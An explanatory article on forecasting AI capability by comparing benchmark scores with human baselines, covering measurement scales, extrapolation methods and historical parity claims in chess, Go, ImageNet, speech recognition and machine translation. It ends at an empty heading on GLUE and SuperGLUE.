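# Forecasting AI Capability from Benchmark Scores Compared with Human Experts

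## What a comparison with experts and a trend line require

Forecasting AI capability from benchmark scores means comparing AI systems' test results with people's and extending the trend to estimate when the systems will catch up. The practice goes back to chess programs, whose makers could rate them on the same scale as human players. Researchers now apply the same reasoning to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, using tests of mathematics, science, programming and office work. Benchmarks also matter for regulation. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lists them among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

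### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, gives GSM8K as an example. Its tasks are grade-school word problems, and an answer counts as right if it matches the key exactly. Its designers meant it to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning.

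OSWorld, a test of computer use from 2024, illustrates most of the other terms. The model receives a virtual computer and an instruction, such as duplicating the last two slides of a presentation, and a script checks the final state of the machine. People completed 72% of the tasks, according to a review by the research organisation Epoch AI. That figure is the human baseline, the score that a stated group of people obtained, or that someone estimates they would obtain. The people it describes are the reference group, in this case college students. They took a median of two minutes per task, and Epoch suspects that many of the slower attempts came from students learning an unfamiliar program. Professional image editors would be a different reference group and would probably do better on the image-editing tasks.

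Parity means that a model's score equals the human baseline on one benchmark. Frontier models, which are among the most capable at their release, have passed it on OSWorld. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August 2026, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the leading agent at 90.2%. The comparison is rough because the students who set the human baseline worked on the original tasks, while the models took a version whose instructions the OSWorld team had largely rewritten in July 2025. If the changes made the tasks easier, the students would have scored higher on the new version too.

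A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates better models from worse ones. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) expect that OpenAI's o1 and o3, which clearly differ in strength, would both get almost everything right on WinoGrande, an older and easier test. The ceiling can be below 100%. Epoch found serious errors in about 10% of OSWorld's tasks, so a score near 90% may leave little room for improvement.

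The chance score is the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. A model that scores 40% on such a test is only a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score, since (40 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 0.2. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, explains that Epoch rescales scores so that chance counts as zero before combining benchmarks into a single index.

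Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. For most people, "computer use" means working through windows and menus. Epoch found that about 15% of the tasks in OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, need only typed commands, and that on another 30% a short program can replace much of the pointing and clicking. A model could therefore score higher on OSWorld by becoming a better programmer. Such gaps are common, and often nobody has looked for them. Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity, and 32.4% compared models with a human baseline.

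### Three claims that need different evidence

When a model scores above a group of experts, people tend to run three claims together:

- The model outscores these people on this test.
- The model has the ability that the test stands for.
- The model can do the experts' job.

The claim about the test requires the least: a sound answer key, enough questions, and people who worked under comparable conditions. Its wording can still mislead. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes the "superhuman" scores that language models reach on many benchmarks as scores above average human accuracy on the questions. A score above that average is little evidence of how a model compares with specialists unless the people tested were specialists.

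For the claim about ability, Salaudeen and colleagues consider a system that correctly answers 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. They regard it as a modest step to infer that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, and a far larger one to infer that it reasons about mathematics at the level of a human expert. (Even the modest step should be checked, because olympiad problems require no university mathematics.) They also warn against discarding the score altogether, since a result too narrow to establish reasoning may still support a more limited claim.

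Combining many tests reduces the influence of any one test's quirks, but it does not show what the combined score measures. Kearns applied the standard statistical methods to a large collection of language-model results and found that the dominant factor looked like a proxy for model size.

OSWorld's successor illustrates how much a test score can differ from the ability it is meant to measure. Epoch AI describes OSWorld 2.0 as 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of roughly 1.6 hours. The best entry on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, completed 44.33% of them in full. Models that had overtaken students on two-minute tasks still failed most of the long ones. The same entry scored 77.67% with credit for partly finished work, so a forecaster must first decide which of the two scores to extrapolate.

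Claiming that a model can do the job requires further inferences. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a typical chain: a model does well on a test, a company builds a product on it, professionals review the product's output, and an organisation relies on the result. Each stage concerns a different object, and the benchmark covers only the first. A legal benchmark may supply the relevant text with every question, whereas a research request in a law firm requires finding current authority, comparing sources and writing a memo with citations. Reynolds's central point is that two well-supported inferences do not always make a well-supported chain, because the second study may start from something other than what the first established. He cites vendors who advertised legal-research tools as free of hallucination (invented content) because of how they had built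 them. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. The vendors argued from the tools' design rather than a test score, but they too drew a conclusion about finished work from evidence about a component.

A firm can also test the job claim without the benchmark, by trying a system on a sample of its own cases under its usual review. This gives the firm direct evidence about that work, and the exam score adds little to it.

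### Anchoring and extending

Every forecast of this kind takes two steps. The forecaster first relates the scores to human performance, usually by drawing a horizontal line at the human baseline. Some methods use a scale that already incorporates human performance. Chess ratings do this, as do time horizons, which measure a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, with length defined as the time a skilled human needs. The forecaster then fits a curve to past scores, extends it beyond the last observation, and reads off the date at which it meets the line.

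Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, write that trend extrapolation rests on observable data and has a reasonable record in neighbouring fields such as computer hardware. Its weakness, they write, is that it assumes continuity, which rules out both breakthroughs and plateaus. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, considers extrapolation the more reliable method for tasks that AI systems already do with some minimal competence, but a poor one for tasks they can barely do. Scores near zero hardly move, so a straight line through them might put success decades or centuries away. Erdil notes that benchmark scores have repeatedly failed to follow straight lines.

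Whether a trend line is straight depends on the scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences in score represent equal differences in the thing measured, just as going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise in temperature as going from 20 to 30. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) classes a leaderboard ranking as ordinal because it shows that model A is better than model B, "but not by how much". Formally, an ordinal scale keeps its meaning under any transformation that preserves the order, while an interval scale keeps its meaning only under a change of zero point, unit or both.

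Percentage scores are an interval scale for counting correct answers, since a ten-point gain on a given benchmark always means the same number of additional correct answers. As a measure of ability, they may be only ordinal, meaning that a higher score indicates more ability but not how much more. The questions that take a score from 85% to 95% may be much harder than those that take it from 45% to 55%, in which case the two gains represent different amounts of progress. Estimating a rate of progress, or a date from that rate, requires a scale on which equal gains represent equal progress.

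### One set of scores, three dates

In a hypothetical case, a model scores 40% on a benchmark, the best model a year later scores 60%, and experts score 90%. When will models match the experts' score?

If the score keeps rising in a straight line by 20 percentage points a year, it will close the remaining 30-point gap and reach parity in 30 / 20 = 1.5 years.

This forecast assumes that the model's log-odds rise in a straight line. The odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. In one year, the model's odds rose from 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67 to 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, a factor of 2.25, so its log-odds rose by ln 2.25 = 0.81. The experts' odds are 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, six times the model's present odds. At that rate, the model would match the experts in ln 6 / ln 2.25 = 1.79 / 0.81 = 2.2 years.

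**This projection assumes that the error rate falls by the same fraction each year.** The model's error rate fell from 60% to 40% in a year, a cut of one third. The experts' error rate is 10%, so the model matches them when 40 × (2/3)ᵗ = 10, which gives t = ln 4 / ln 1.5 ≈ 3.4 years.

| Years after the second test | Straight line in points | Straight line in log-odds | Error cut by a third each year |
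|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 77% | 73% |
| 2 | 100% | 88% | 82% |
| 3 | 120% (impossible) | 94% | 88% |
| 4 | 140% (impossible) | 97% | 92% |

All three curves pass through both observations, so the data don't show which one is right. Reynolds makes a related point about benchmarks, using a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Past observations always fit several conflicting extrapolations equally well, so we need a reason besides fit to pick one.

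The straight line in points would be justified if ability rose steadily and the questions were spread evenly in difficulty over the range in question. Ho and colleagues assume that a score rises roughly linearly with capability as long as the benchmark is neither too easy nor too hard for the model. That makes the line a fair approximation for a short step through the middle of the scale. But an expert score of 90% lies outside the middle, and the line reaches 100% within about two years.

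The case for log-odds assumes an S-shaped relationship between capability and score. Ho and colleagues use the equation score = σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is a slope that reflects how widely the tasks vary in difficulty, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Rearranging gives log-odds = α(C − D), so if capability rises linearly over time, the log-odds do too. When they fitted this equation to data from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, without using dates, the estimated capability of the best models rose roughly linearly over time.

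That is real support, but it does not prove that the capability scale is an interval scale. The equation comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tasks together. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports a dispute about such scales. Some researchers hold that ratios of odds are meaningful in themselves. Others reply that stretching the fitted ability scale in any way that keeps the order gives an equally valid model. If they are right, the trend is straight partly because of the equation chosen.

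The error rate would fall by a constant fraction each year if two regularities held. The first is that it falls as a power of training compute, X, so that error = k × X⁻ᵇ. The second is that X grows by a constant factor g each year. The error rate is then multiplied by g⁻ᵇ every year. Sarma and colleagues report that training compute for frontier models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010, and that performance has improved as a power law. With fivefold growth, b would have to be about 0.25 to produce the invented model's progress. The first regularity is less certain than the second. As Kearns explains, the original scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text like the text it trained on, and someone still has to show that errors on the benchmark follow the same course.

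Small details of the test also change the forecast dates. If the questions have four options and the forecaster corrects for guessing, the log-odds date moves from 2.2 years to 1.6, while the other two dates don't change. If faulty questions cap the attainable score at 95% and the forecaster measures both curves against that cap, the log-odds date becomes 2.7 years and the error-cut date 4.3. With a cap of 90%, neither curve ever reaches the expert score. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. On a test of 100 questions, the 95% interval for the yearly gain runs from about 6 to 34 points if the two results are treated as independent. Only 16.0% of the articles in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

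The reference group matters just as much. With people who score 70% in place of the experts, the three methods give 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7 years. The choice of curve hardly matters for a modest baseline a short way ahead, but it matters a great deal for experts near the top of the scale, which is the comparison forecasters usually care about.

### Questions for each effort

The number of people tested, their qualifications and how they were recruited all affect what a human score can represent. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits a claim about people in general, but not one about surgeons or mathematicians.

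The same paper recommends giving people and models identical instructions, answer formats and access to tools. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that developers report how they made the two conditions comparable and what differences remain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, describes one such difference: evaluators may grade people only on questions that match their expertise. The resulting baseline describes a panel of specialists, and perhaps no single member could reach it across the whole test.

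A forecaster who extends a trend line should justify the choice of scale, because percentage points, log-odds, error rates, ratings and task lengths each depend on an assumption about what counts as equal progress.

A forecast resolves when its date arrives and someone can compare the prediction with the outcome. This requires a named benchmark, a fixed version of it and a stated threshold. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of work on artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level. Forecasts about single benchmarks resolve much sooner, so they provide some track record, but correctly predicting when AI will match human experts on a test confirms only the claim about that test.

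## Chess and Go: the first trends measured against masters, 1950s to 2016

Chess had a numerical scale of skill long before computers could challenge the best players. In 1959 the United States Chess Federation asked a committee led by the physicist Arpad Elo to revise its ratings. The federation introduced his system in 1960, and FIDE, the world federation, adopted it in 1970. A program that played in rated tournaments could earn a rating by the same rules as people, so forecasters could plot machine progress on a scale that already ran from club players to the world champion.

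### How the Elo rating works

Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, describes a system in which a difference in rating converts into a probability of scoring, and a score converts back into a difference in rating. A win counts one point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. In the formula's usual modern form, the expected score of player A against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

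where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Only the difference between them matters. If A has 1950 points and B has 1750, the exponent is −0.5 and E is 0.76, so A should score about 7.6 points in ten games, through any mix of wins and draws. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99.

After a game, a player's new rating is R + K × (S − E), where R is the old rating, S is the actual score, E is the expected score and K controls how fast ratings move. FIDE (2023) sets K at 40 for newcomers, 20 for most players below 2400 and 10 for those who have reached 2400. The player rated 1750 has an expected score of 0.24 against the one rated 1950, so with a K of 20, a win adds 20 × 0.76, or about 15 points. A draw adds about 5 points and a loss subtracts about 5. Players rated below their true strength keep scoring more than expected, so their ratings rise until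 their scores match expectations.

Elo meant his ratings to form an interval scale, in which the log-odds of the expected score rise linearly with the rating difference. Later scales of ability and difficulty for language models make the same assumption, with a test question in place of the opponent. In chess, anyone can check whether a 200-point lead yields a score of 76% at every level, and it did not always do so. According to course notes from the University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), the statistician Jeff Sonas found that FIDE's ratings had become poor predictors, mainly below 2000. In March 2024 FIDE compressed the range from 1000 to 2000 into the range from 1400 to 2000 and left higher ratings unchanged. A 200-point gap in the compressed range shrank to 120 points, which lowers the stronger player's expected score from 76% to 67%.

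The rating scale is convenient for forecasting because people and machines can play each other under the same rules, and because thousands of players are spread along it. FIDE's list of July 2015 had 5,323 active players rated between 2200 and 2299, 187 between 2600 and 2699, and four above 2800. A program's rating therefore shows which players it can compete with. Unlike a benchmark with a single human baseline, the scale has many human levels, so forecasters can see a program's progress years before it reaches the champion's level.

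The scale also has no maximum score. The Buffalo notes put the best chess programs above 3600, about 800 points above the best humans. That figure is less reliable than a human rating, because today's programs play almost entirely against each other and their ratings are linked to human ratings through a long chain of older games.

### Search depth and the date of a computer champion

Programmers disagreed about how to make computers play chess well. The Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge* contrasts programs that tried to recognise patterns as people do with programs that examined as many positions as possible. Belle, which Ken Thompson and Joe Condon began building at Bell Laboratories in 1977, used brute force. By 1980 its special circuitry could examine 160,000 positions a second. IEEE Spectrum's *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine* reports that its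 search deepened from four plies to eight in 1978, a ply being one player's turn. In 1983 Belle became the first computer to earn the title of master, which in the United States requires a rating of 2200.

Monty Newborn, a computer scientist, had suggested that doubling the speed of a brute-force program adds about 100 rating points. If each further ply multiplies the work by 5.5, it takes log₂ 5.5 = 2.46 doublings and should add roughly 250 points. Thompson tested the effect of depth by making Belle play itself. In one experiment, versions that differed only by one ply of search played series of twenty games. His results matched Newborn's rule between four and six plies, but ratings rose more slowly than the rule predicted at greater depths.

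Faster hardware added less to a program's rating as programs improved. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) gives a gain of only 30 to 60 rating points per doubling of hardware speed. Better software made up much of the difference. A forum experiment, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, attributes 30–50% of the progress over a recent decade to computing power and the rest to algorithms. A forecast that extrapolated processor speeds and assumed a fixed rating gain per doubling would have missed both effects, whereas the ratings already included them.

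In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated chess programs' ratings and predicted that a computer would become champion by 1998. By his later account, programs were gaining about 45 points a year while the best human rating hardly moved. At that pace, they would gain 360 points in eight years.

Both assumptions held up well. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by AI Impacts, a group that studies the history and pace of AI progress, puts a program at about 800 points in 1957 and the best program at 2902 in 2006, an average gain of 43 points a year. The human record in 2006 was still Garry Kasparov's 2851, and Magnus Carlsen raised it only to 2882 in 2014.

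IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Kasparov 3½–2½ in a six-game match in May 1997, one year earlier than Kurzweil had predicted. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of the machine 4–2 in 1996.

AI Impacts points out that the 1997 result does not show that Deep Blue deserved a higher rating than Kasparov. Its 58% score corresponds to a 57-point lead in FIDE's conversion table. But the match had only six games, so a rough 95% interval for the true difference runs from well over 100 points in Kasparov's favour to about 300 in Deep Blue's.

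Programs took the higher rating later than they won a match against the champion. AI Impacts dates the rating crossover to 2006, when the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list put Rybka 1.2 at 2902. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, which uses the same association's lists, has Shredder 9 passing human level by 2005. By ratings, Kurzweil's forecast was seven or eight years early. Part of the delay comes from hardware, since these programs ran on ordinary personal computers and Deep Blue on purpose-built chips. Even so, the same trend line can look nearly perfect if "champion" means winning a match and rather optimistic if it means leading the ratings.

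In a 1957 address, published the next year, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrongly predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. They had almost no data to extrapolate from. In 1951, Alan Turing had worked through his chess algorithm by hand and lost to a weak player (Schaeffer 2001). The first complete chess program dates from about 1957, and the American chess federation had not yet adopted Elo's ratings.

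If that program really had about 800 points, reaching champion level at 2800 within a decade would have required gaining 200 points a year, more than four times the pace that programs later sustained. AI Impacts found no original source for the 800, so the ratio is rough. Still, a forecaster in 1983 could have extended a line from 800 in 1957 through Belle's 2200 and predicted that programs would reach 2800 in 1994. A quarter-century of results had made a useful forecast possible, but by then programs had only 600 points left to gain.

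### Go and a change of method

Deep search worked poorly in Go because the game has an estimated 10^360 possible lines of play, against 10^123 for chess, and because programmers struggled to write a rule for judging who was ahead in an unfinished position. From about 2006 the leading programs judged positions by playing out many semi-random games from them and counting the wins, and they improved steadily with this method. In 2014, just after his program Crazy Stone used a four-stone head start to beat a professional, Rémi Coulom guessed that an even match with a top player might be ten years away.

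In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation, by four games to one. AlphaGo still searched ahead, but it used neural networks trained on expert games and on games against itself to propose moves and estimate who was winning. The earlier rate of improvement had been measured on programs without such networks. Chess programs had undergone no comparable change before Deep Blue, whose designers mainly made its search faster and its evaluation of positions more accurate.

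Coulom had guessed rather than fitted a curve, and others were more hopeful. In January 2015 Grace wrote that Go programs were "not yet superhuman, but getting close". The remaining distance was also hard to judge from Go ranks, which run from 30 kyu for beginners up through amateur and professional dan grades. The top grades seem to lie closer together than the lower ones, so counting grades gained per year would mix steps of different sizes.

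Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, prefers 2017 as the date when a program became the best Go player. In May of that year, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in a three-game match. By October, a newer version was winning 89 games out of 100 against the version that had played him. Grace infers that the newer version would win most games against Ke Jie if the older one could win more than 11%. The same reasoning underlies Elo's formula, in which odds multiply along a chain of opponents. If the newer version's odds against the older are 89/11, and the older version's odds against Ke Jie are 11/89, then the newer version's odds against Ke Jie are 89/11 × 11/89 = 1, or even. This assumes that strength is a single quantity, so that no player is unusually vulnerable to a particular opponent's style.

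### How long machines took to cross the human range

How long machines take to get from beginner to champion is relevant to a dispute about AI in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that the distance from a "village idiot" to Einstein is tiny on the full scale of possible minds. If so, AI might pass through the human range almost before anyone noticed. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* compares this view with AI's record in particular skills.

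The table lists the group's estimates. The estimates for tasks other than chess and Go come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), Korzekwa (2020) on the video game StarCraft, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) on labelling photographs.

| Field | Beginner level | Champion or trained level | Years between | Main weakness of the estimate |
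|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 | No known source for the 1957 rating |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 | Early strength rests on informed guesses |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 | The champion withdrew through illness after six draws |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 20 | The program beat one strong professional, who was not the champion |
| ImageNet photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | The upper mark is the better of two trained annotators |

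The case of medicine is less clear. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson says that software for detecting this eye disease took about ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it. But the dates given are twenty years apart, 1996 for the first algorithm and 2016 for the one that matched eight ophthalmologists.

In these games, at least, programs took decades to cross the range of human skill. Grace infers that general AI would also need some time to get from the competence of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher. If many separate skills each pass through the human range gradually and at different times, their combination should not pass through it much faster.

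That inference depends on how closely board games resemble other work, and AI Impacts concedes that its best-documented cases are nearly all board games. One likely difference is training. A chess champion has studied for many years and a beginner has not, so the 2,000 points between them reflect practice as well as native ability. A commenter on Grace's article made this objection and added that games may survive as competitions because people improve so much at them with practice. The crossing time in chess would then be weak evidence of how far apart two equally trained people are.

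Grace also uses the weak correlation between brain size and intelligence to derive a very rough figure of 300 Elo points per doubling of brain size. At that rate, a gain of 2,000 points would take about seven doublings. Chess programs gained 30 to 60 points from each doubling of hardware, so the same gain would take them 33 to 67 doublings. An AI that scaled as brains seem to could make that gain much sooner, though Grace calls each correlation in the calculation problematic.

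The similarity of human brains does not settle the matter in Yudkowsky's favour either. AI Impacts observes that breaking a random part of a machine can make it much worse, but this does not show that the machine was easy to build or would be easy to improve. Harmful mutations could likewise produce large differences between people whose brains share nearly the same design. The crossing times are good evidence that machines do not always pass quickly through the human range, but weak evidence about how long a general system would take. The time varies greatly by task, as the three years on ImageNet show.

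In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with the game. Deep Blue beat the champion by examining roughly 200 million positions a second, but it could only play chess. Kurzweil's trend line came within a year of the match, but it could not have tested Hofstadter's idea because the ratings recorded only the results of chess games.

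## Claims that machines matched humans at vision, speech and language, 2012 to 2021

Researchers could compare chess programs with thousands of human players who already had ratings. Tests that used photographs, telephone calls or news articles had no such ratings, so researchers had to recruit people to take them and set a human baseline. Between 2015 and 2021, several teams announced that a machine had equalled or beaten the human score, sometimes by a tenth of a percentage point. Other researchers then examined which people had taken the tests and under what conditions.

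### ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs from the internet. In its annual contest, which began in 2010, programs sorted images into 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each image, and the organisers counted an error only if the official label was not among the five. This measure is called top-5 error. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the winner's top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012 and 6.7% in 2014.

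In February 2015, He, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* that a combination of six neural networks had an error of 4.94%, compared with 5.1% for humans. They called it the first published result to surpass humans on this test. They also said that machine vision had not overtaken human vision in general, because programs still made obvious mistakes with everyday objects.

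The 5.1% was the error rate of one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford University. Karpathy recounts in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (2014) that he first thought of using crowd workers or paid undergraduates, but the task proved too hard for them. Even with the list of categories cut to about 100, people in his laboratory had error rates of up to 13–15%. So he practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 himself, at about one a minute, with 13 sample photographs beside each category. A second annotator, who practised on 100 images and labelled 258, had an error rate of 12.0%.

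Many of Karpathy's errors had little to do with eyesight. Russakovsky and colleagues attribute 37% of them to fine distinctions, such as those between about 120 dog breeds, and 24% to his not realising that the right category was on the list. Fine distinctions caused only 7% of the errors made by GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, but small or thin objects, such as a quill in someone's hand, caused 21% of its errors and none of Karpathy's.

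The lead of 0.16 points was also too small to establish which of the two was better. Karpathy's score comes from 1,500 images, so its 95% interval runs from about 4.0% to 6.2%.

In a note of February 2015, Karpathy warned that "human accuracy is not a point". People make fewer errors with more effort and training, and he guessed that a group of dedicated experts might get down to 3%. The forecast date of parity would have depended considerably on which human was chosen. The 2013 winner, at 11.7%, had already passed the second annotator. The winning error fell by about 36% a year from 2012 to 2014, and continuing at that rate from September 2014 would have brought it to 5.1% in April 2015 and 3% in June 2016. Errors did keep falling at about that rate. He's team passed 5.1% after five months, and the contest's 2016 winner had an error of 2.99%.

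*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison with a different scoring rule. The researchers objected that allowing five guesses makes some distinctions trivial, since a program unsure about a turtle can name all five turtle categories. Scoring one guess against one label is too strict, because about a fifth of the images have more than one correct label. Three of the researchers therefore spent months reviewing the predictions of 72 models to decide which labels to accept. Each model or person then got one guess per image, and any accepted label counted as correct.

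Five of the researchers served as the human labellers. They trained for about two months, wrote a 400-page guide to the categories and could consult 100 sample photographs of each. They labelled 1,000 of the original images and 1,000 from a newer test set. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) had built that set by closely following the original procedure. Models had scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original.

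| Accuracy with one guess | Original images | New images | Original images, objects only | New images, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a network from 2015 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
| FixRes, the best model tested | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Least accurate of the five people | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Most accurate on the original images | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

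The best model of 2020 fell within the range of the five people on the original images but did worse than all of them on the new ones. Three of the five had seen the test images during the earlier review, which might have helped them, but the other two also beat the best model. The people did worst on dogs and other animals, as Karpathy had. Shankar and colleagues put their five labellers 3 to 9 points above the models of early 2015, when the first claims of superhuman accuracy appeared.

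Later models outscored the best human labeller overall. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, scored two newer models on the same 1,000 original images. The better model reached 98.6%, against 97.4% for the best person, or about 14 errors against 26. On objects, the person still led by 99.0% to 98.8%, a difference of roughly one image. The researchers did not repeat the human comparison on the new images, where the gap had been widest.

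A panel also inspected every apparent mistake and accepted nearly half of them as correct. For example, one model had answered "bagel" for a photograph of an unbaked bagel labelled "dough". But the panel judged about 40% of one model's remaining mistakes, and 36% of the other's, to be obvious to anyone who knew the categories.

AI Impacts gives a three-year crossing time for ImageNet, with an end date of 2015 based on Karpathy's 5.1% error rate. Using Shankar's best labeller as the trained person instead would move the end date to between 2020 and 2022 and lengthen the crossing time to eight to ten years.

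### Conversational speech

Researchers score a transcript by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. The standard recordings for telephone conversation came from a two-part test held in 2000. The Switchboard part has strangers discussing an assigned topic, while the CallHome part has friends and relatives talking about whatever they like.

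*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported that a Microsoft system had an error rate of 5.8% on Switchboard and 11.0% on CallHome, compared with 5.9% and 11.3% for professional transcribers.

Until then, researchers had usually cited a human error rate of 4%, which Microsoft's team could trace only to a "personal communication". To replace that figure, the team added the recordings to the weekly batch that Microsoft sent to a commercial transcription company. One transcriber typed each clip, and a second listened and made corrections. They heard the same short clips as the machine, with only one side of the conversation. The baseline therefore measures the routine work of professionals who did not know they would be compared with a computer.

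More careful transcribers do better. Microsoft's report mentions an earlier study, on different recordings, in which very careful transcribers differed from each other on 4.1–4.5% of words and quick ones on 9.6%.

IBM then measured people on the same recordings. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) reported human error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, both from the best of three transcribers after a fourth person had checked the work. Microsoft's error rate on Switchboard was 0.7 points above this new baseline, and on CallHome its system made about 60% more errors than IBM's best transcriber. IBM's researchers concluded that parity was attainable on Switchboard but not yet achieved, and that on CallHome it was "a distant dream".

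| Word error rate | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers, 2016 | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber, 2017 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

The baseline changed because IBM chose different people and reported the best of them. Microsoft's figure is more useful to a company deciding whether to replace its transcription supplier, since it measures the service the company was buying. IBM's is closer to what attentive listeners can make out. The two figures differ much more on CallHome, perhaps because extra care helps more with informal talk. Machines also had a particular disadvantage on CallHome because, according to IBM's researchers, nearly all the available training recordings resembled Switchboard.

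In August 2017, ten months after the first announcement, Microsoft reported that a newer system had matched IBM's figure of 5.1% on Switchboard. So even by IBM's stricter baseline, the original claim was less than a year early for conversations between strangers. The claim was less well supported for conversation in general, because CallHome was half of the evidence and IBM's transcriber did far better on it.

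### Chinese-English news translation

A sentence has many good translations, so people have to judge translation quality, whereas photograph labels and speech transcripts can be checked against an answer key. A human baseline in translation therefore depends on both the translators and the raters.

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that a Microsoft system had matched professional translators on a standard set of news articles from 2017 and had done significantly better than crowd workers without professional training. The team defined parity as no statistically significant difference between raters' scores for the machine and human translations. This definition makes parity easier to reach when raters miss differences that an expert would see. Microsoft's raters were bilingual crowd workers who scored one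 sentence at a time.

Two groups reassessed the claim within months, using the translations that Microsoft had released. In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) varied who the raters were, how much surrounding text they saw and which language an article was first written in. Some of the "Chinese" articles were themselves translations into Chinese. Translated prose tends to be simpler and more regular than original writing, and is easier to translate back into English. When the researchers kept only articles first written in Chinese, they found evidence that the system had not reached parity. Professional translators also agreed with one another more than non-experts did and were better at telling human from machine translations.

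In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli and colleagues (2018) had professional translators with an average of 13.7 years of experience compare human and machine translations of 55 whole articles and of separate sentences. One group judged whether the English conveyed the meaning of the Chinese, and another whether it read well. Both groups showed a stronger preference for the human version when they read whole articles, probably because some errors are invisible in a single sentence. For example, if a program gives the same company two different names in consecutive sentences, each sentence can look fine on its own.

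In a later joint paper, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) attributed Microsoft's parity finding to weaknesses in the evaluation design, and counted significantly fewer errors in the professional translations than in the machine's. Microsoft's design had followed what the field then considered best practice, which makes the case more worrying for anyone who relies on such results. Toral and colleagues also found important problems in the professional translations, so the human standard was not especially high.

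The dispute was not about Microsoft's finding that the system beat untrained crowd translators, or about whether the system had progressed, since raters who saw only isolated sentences did not clearly prefer the human version. All three reassessments used one system's output from 2018. They show that the announcement was premature, but not when a later system reached parity under the stricter conditions.

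### GLUE and SuperGLUE

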